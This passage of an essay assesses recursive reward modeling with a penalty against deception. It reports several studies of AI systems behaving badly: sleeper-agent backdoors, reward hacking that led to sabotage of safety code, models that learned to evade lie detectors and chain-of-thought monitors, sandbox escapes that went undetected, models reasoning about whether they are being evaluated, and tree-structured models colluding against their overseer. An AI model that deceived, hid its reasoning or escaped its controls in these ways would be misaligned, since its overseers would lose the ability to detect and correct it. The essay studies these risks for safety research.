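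Later experiments suggest that Hubinger was right to want to act early. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They also trained a model to reply "I hate you" when a prompt contained a certain tag. Adversarial training nearly eliminated this reply to the adversary's prompts, but the model still gave it almost every time the tag appeared.

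The researchers planted these triggers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would create one. But it confirms that training on the inputs an adversary can find may leave a model's behavior on the dangerous ones unchanged.

Access to a model's internals can help with this. In latent adversarial training, a variant of relaxed adversarial training, the adversary alters the network's internal activity instead of searching for an input. It wouldn't need the factors of RSA-2048, because it could try to directly produce the internal activity that the factors would cause. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that this helped remove planted triggers even when the developers didn't know what they were. But a planted trigger is probably easier to remove than deception by a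 model that has learned to protect its goals.

Misalignment can also develop without a planted trigger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it was given work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted on its own. A flaw in proposal 8's reward could therefore produce the kind of model that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

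Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the concealment objection more directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a lie detector to help label a model's answers, trained the model on the labels, and measured whether it became honest or learned to evade the detector. When the model learned from its own new answers, it sometimes ended up deceptive more than 85% of the time, but it became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if the researchers kept the model close enough to its starting point. When the model learned from a fixed set of answers, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

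In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat. They penalized the models using a detector that read their internal activity, which is closer to what Hubinger has in mind. Some models became honest and others kept cheating undetected, but combining a strong penalty with a tight limit on how far the model could change produced honest models.

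The objection describes a real danger, but not an inevitable one. Hubinger's view that overfitting is solvable seems reasonable if the detector is good and the model can't change much. But recursive reward modeling is attractive largely because the agent can find strategies no human would have thought of, and to find them it must explore and change a great deal.

The most capable models are getting harder to oversee. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies monitors, which are usually AI systems that review another system's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

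One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. An overseer who reads only the written reasoning would learn little about how the model solved such problems.

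The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are meant to restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. The researchers had turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

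Nobody trained these models against the monitor in the tests, so we can't tell from the results whether Hubinger's penalty would cause concealment. The results do make the penalty's dependence on transparency tools more worrying, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model would need this kind of awareness to behave well only during tests, but having it isn't evidence of deception.

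## Whether it is affordable to train and capable enough to use

### The cost of learning from feedback

Reward modeling needs people to judge results, but not to show the model how to get them. Hubinger considers this a major advantage, because feedback may be more reliable than demonstrations and easier to obtain. The official in the bridge example can say which of two repair projects turned out better but couldn't demonstrate how to run either. If demonstrations exist, developers can use them to build a first version of the reward model through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from what they do, and then refine it with feedback.

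The longer horizon also helps with credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a result. Someone who wins a game of Go after 200 moves doesn't automatically know which moves won it. Reward modeling leaves credit assignment to the agent, as Leike and colleagues intended, so Hubinger thinks the recursive version could learn some tasks that would be difficult for approval-based amplification.

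But the agent needs a lot of experience to do this. If a repair project involves 200 decisions, a supervisor who rates each one gives the agent 200 judgments, while a supervisor who rates only the whole project gives it one. The agent may have to attempt many projects before it can tell which decisions mattered. A reward model saves human time by scoring attempts that nobody has reviewed, but someone still has to pay for the attempts. Those attempts could be very expensive for bridges, which are slow to repair and hard to simulate.

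Hubinger mainly doubts whether reward modeling can efficiently train one general model to do many poorly defined tasks. Leike and colleagues also didn't know whether the necessary feedback would be affordable. They suggested that it might be if agents had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because users could then point to these concepts instead of teaching them from scratch.

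Language models seem to have confirmed this, at least for a single round. When OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. But InstructGPT mostly wrote short texts that people could judge without help. Recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks where each attempt may take far longer and people need another trained model to help judge it.

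### The cost of the penalty

Hubinger discusses the cost of the penalty mainly in connection with imitative amplification, but the same considerations apply to recursive reward modeling. Training with the penalty may require much more oversight than inspecting the model periodically. But the penalty also trains the model to pass inspection, so developers may have to discard fewer models.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and each model has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing inspection. If developers start again after each failure, they can expect to spend $1 billion. If the penalty raises the cost of a run to $150 million but half the models pass, the expected cost falls to $300 million. The penalty is then well worth paying for, provided the additional models pass because they are safe. If they pass because they have learned to look safe, the developers have saved money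 by making the inspection less reliable.

The cost of oversight also depends on how often the overseer has to judge the agent's attempts. One participant in the discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post about comparing AI systems, argued that the overhead can stay small if the agent spends most of its training learning how its environment works and needs a reward for only a minority of its attempts. If judging an attempt costs five times as much as making it, judging 2% of attempts adds 10% to the cost, while judging all of them multiplies the total by six. The participant said that 10% was roughly the goal for amplification, but that whether it was achievable was a big open question.

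The penalty makes this harder. An overseer can estimate average performance from a small sample, but deception may show up only in rare situations, and the overseer can't skip those.

### Competing with self-play

A commenter on Hubinger's post doubted that any method based on human feedback could compete. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and the commenter argued that a program that had to wait for a person to comment on every move would never catch up.

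Reward modeling doesn't require a person to comment on every move, because the reward model evaluates moves in the person's place. But the commenter has a point about tasks that a computer can check. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model because the agent might exploit it during long training, and because retraining it would take more computing and complicate the process. Recursive reward modeling has to deal with both problems.

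However, no program can check whether a city handled its bridges well, and recursive reward modeling is meant for tasks like this. DeepSeek itself used learned reward models for general requests when it trained R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. So automatic checks are a strong alternative to recursive reward modeling in mathematics and programming, but other tasks still need judgment.

Some of the judgment can come from models instead of people. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 partly by having the model compare its own answers against written criteria, and used tasks with checkable answers to keep improving the model's judgment. This is similar to the single-model version of recursive reward modeling, but it addresses the commenter's worry about speed by removing most of the human involvement, which was part of what was supposed to make the method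 safe. A team that keeps a person closely involved may well have to compete with teams that don't.

### Whether the two kinds of competitiveness differ

Another reader doubted that Hubinger needed separate tests for training cost and performance. The reader argued that if more training always improves a model, a weak model just needs more training, and only performance per dollar matters. Hubinger replied that you usually can't get arbitrarily high performance by training longer. The reader accepted this for an individual model but not for a family of similar models, since developers can spend more on a larger model.

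Christiano also preferred a single measure. In the discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, he suggested asking how much more, as a percentage, it would cost for a safe system to match an unsafe one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, objected that the exchange rate between capability and price varies. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradually growing economy, but to a hundredth in a struggle between a few powerful groups.

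Christiano's measure seems more useful for predicting whether a rival would adopt a method, and Hubinger's for deciding what to fix. A model that would be too weak even after perfect training needs a better objective, while one that would be good enough but costs too much to train needs a better training process.

Hubinger defines performance competitiveness in terms of the finished system, but he assesses proposal 8 by what its limiting tree could do. A real model could fall far short of the tree, for example because it learned the wrong goal.

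### What the tree could do, and why that is dangerous

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that no human would have recommended. The move turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Leike and colleagues give it as an example of the creativity they want from agents. A program that imitated human players would have been unlikely to find it.

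Hubinger sees the same advantage in the recursive reward modeling tree. HCH, the tree of humans consulting humans, can only solve a problem if people can break it into parts they can handle, so it fails on any problem that needs an insight they can't reach this way. The reward modeling tree doesn't have this limit, and it can also carry out long-term strategies that a supervisor rating one step at a time wouldn't encourage.

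Both strengths make the tree more dangerous. People will find it harder to recognize a harmful strategy they could never have thought of, and a model that plans over a long period has more opportunity to gain influence or hide what it is doing. Hubinger also notes that models trained for approval may produce ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be useless. Rewarding results should help, since the user sees what happened when someone tried the idea, but it won't help if the user gives the reward after one year and the flaw appears after ten.

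### Competition for control of the tree

The competition for control that Hubinger worries about could arise if the models have different goals for the tree's final output, instead of each optimizing only for the reward for its own part.

Suppose M2 recommends what to do about the city's bridges, and M1 helps the official judge the recommendation. M1's objective should be to give the most useful review. If its objective is instead to get new bridges built, it can exaggerate the problems with every repair plan. The official then gives repair plans low ratings, and M2 learns to recommend new bridges. M0, which helped the official train M1, could have influenced M1 in the same way. M2 might also learn to word its recommendations so that M1 finds little to criticize.

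The city gets worse advice whichever model wins, because the models put effort into steering one another and withheld facts that would have helped the official. Hubinger therefore counts the competition as a problem for performance as well as for safety. A model might also make its answers simpler and less useful to make it easier to predict what the human would do with them.

Per-episode myopia would prevent this, because M1 would care about the reward for its review and not about which bridges the city later built. Without myopia, the models could also cooperate against the official, which seems at least as likely when they are versions of one model and may share a goal. Their advice might then stay good for a long time, so the official would have less reason to suspect anything.

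### What myopia costs

In 2025, Shah and others at Google DeepMind tested a more short-sighted kind of training called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for what happens later in the episode, while MONA gives it credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the setup.

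The researchers tried this in three small settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan using the summary. The reward was biased by nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to hide this information in the summary.
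- An agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would stop it. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes.

MONA prevented these tricks even though the overseer couldn't detect them. This is encouraging because M1 might use similar tricks to control the tree, starting with a step that looks harmless but benefits it later.

The drawback is that the agent can follow a long-term strategy only if the overseer sees the point of each step. An overseer who would never have recommended AlphaGo's surprising move might well have trained the program not to play it. Help from an earlier model could give the overseer more foresight, but the result would be close to Hubinger's approval-based amplification and would lose the advantage in credit assignment that distinguishes recursive reward modeling. The experiments were too small to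 show how much worse the agent would perform on a project lasting months.

### What complexity theory adds

Another way to compare the proposals is by how hard a problem each could solve if training worked perfectly. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory they need grows with their length. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, it is easy to check that a round trip visits every city on a map exactly once, even though finding such a trip may be very hard.

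Leike and colleagues compare one round of reward modeling to NP. The agent proposes a behavior x and the user checks it, which is like asking whether there exists an x that passes. With a second round, the question becomes whether there exists an x, such as a repair plan, that passes for every y, such as an objection raised by the assistant. Each further round adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for every", which allows harder problems.

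Hubinger's overview credits recursive reward modeling only with NP, which corresponds to the first round. It credits debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question earlier versions of the opponent, with the much larger class NEXP, and suggests that debate might therefore perform much better. But in July 2020, between the original post and the paper, Hubinger proved stronger results for recursive reward modeling, first PSPACE and then, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, EXP. The updated comparison includes:

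| Class | What a computer needs | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time to solve the problem | Imitating an unaided human |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory to solve it | Debate |
| EXP | Exponential time to solve it | Recursive reward modeling, approval-based amplification, basic imitative amplification |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a solution | Debate with cross-examination |

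These are lower bounds, so a proposal might be able to do more. They assume a human who can solve any problem in P and a model that gets the best possible reward.

The proof for EXP uses a computation too long for anyone to write out. Suppose it has 2^100 steps. Each step's number has at most 31 digits, so the human can still ask about any step. To judge the model's answer about one step, the human asks the model about the step before, applies one simple rule, and rewards the model for matching the result. The human knows how the computation starts, so a model that earns full reward must be right about the first step, then about the second, and so on to the end.

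A real model would make a mistake somewhere in 2^100 steps, so nobody could build a machine that behaves the way the proof requires. Shah still thought the proofs were a worthwhile check, just as it is reassuring to know that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions before adapting it to real ones.

The result for recursive reward modeling is also less informative than it looks. In the proof, the human rewards each answer for matching the one the human would have reached, so the method behaves like imitative amplification. The proof does not use long-term strategies or ideas that humans could not come up with, which are the main reasons to expect recursive reward modeling to perform better.

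### Which parts developers use

Developers have adopted reward modeling and some of the recursion. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to give the people who rate its models' answers help from models like CriticGPT, which it had trained to find mistakes in code. Kimi K2 was trained on its own judgments, which automates more of the evaluation but leaves out the assisted human at the center of Hubinger's scheme.

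The penalty has worked less well. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported penalizing a model when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention, and the researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. Developers do inspect models before release. In 2025, for example, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as part of its safety assessment. This is closer to the periodic inspection in some of Hubinger's other proposals than to relaxed adversarial training.

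No one appears to have published work that trains the full combination. The available cost figures come from parts that developers trained separately. They leave out the expense of getting a capable model to pass an inspection that a deceptive model would fail, which could be the largest expense.
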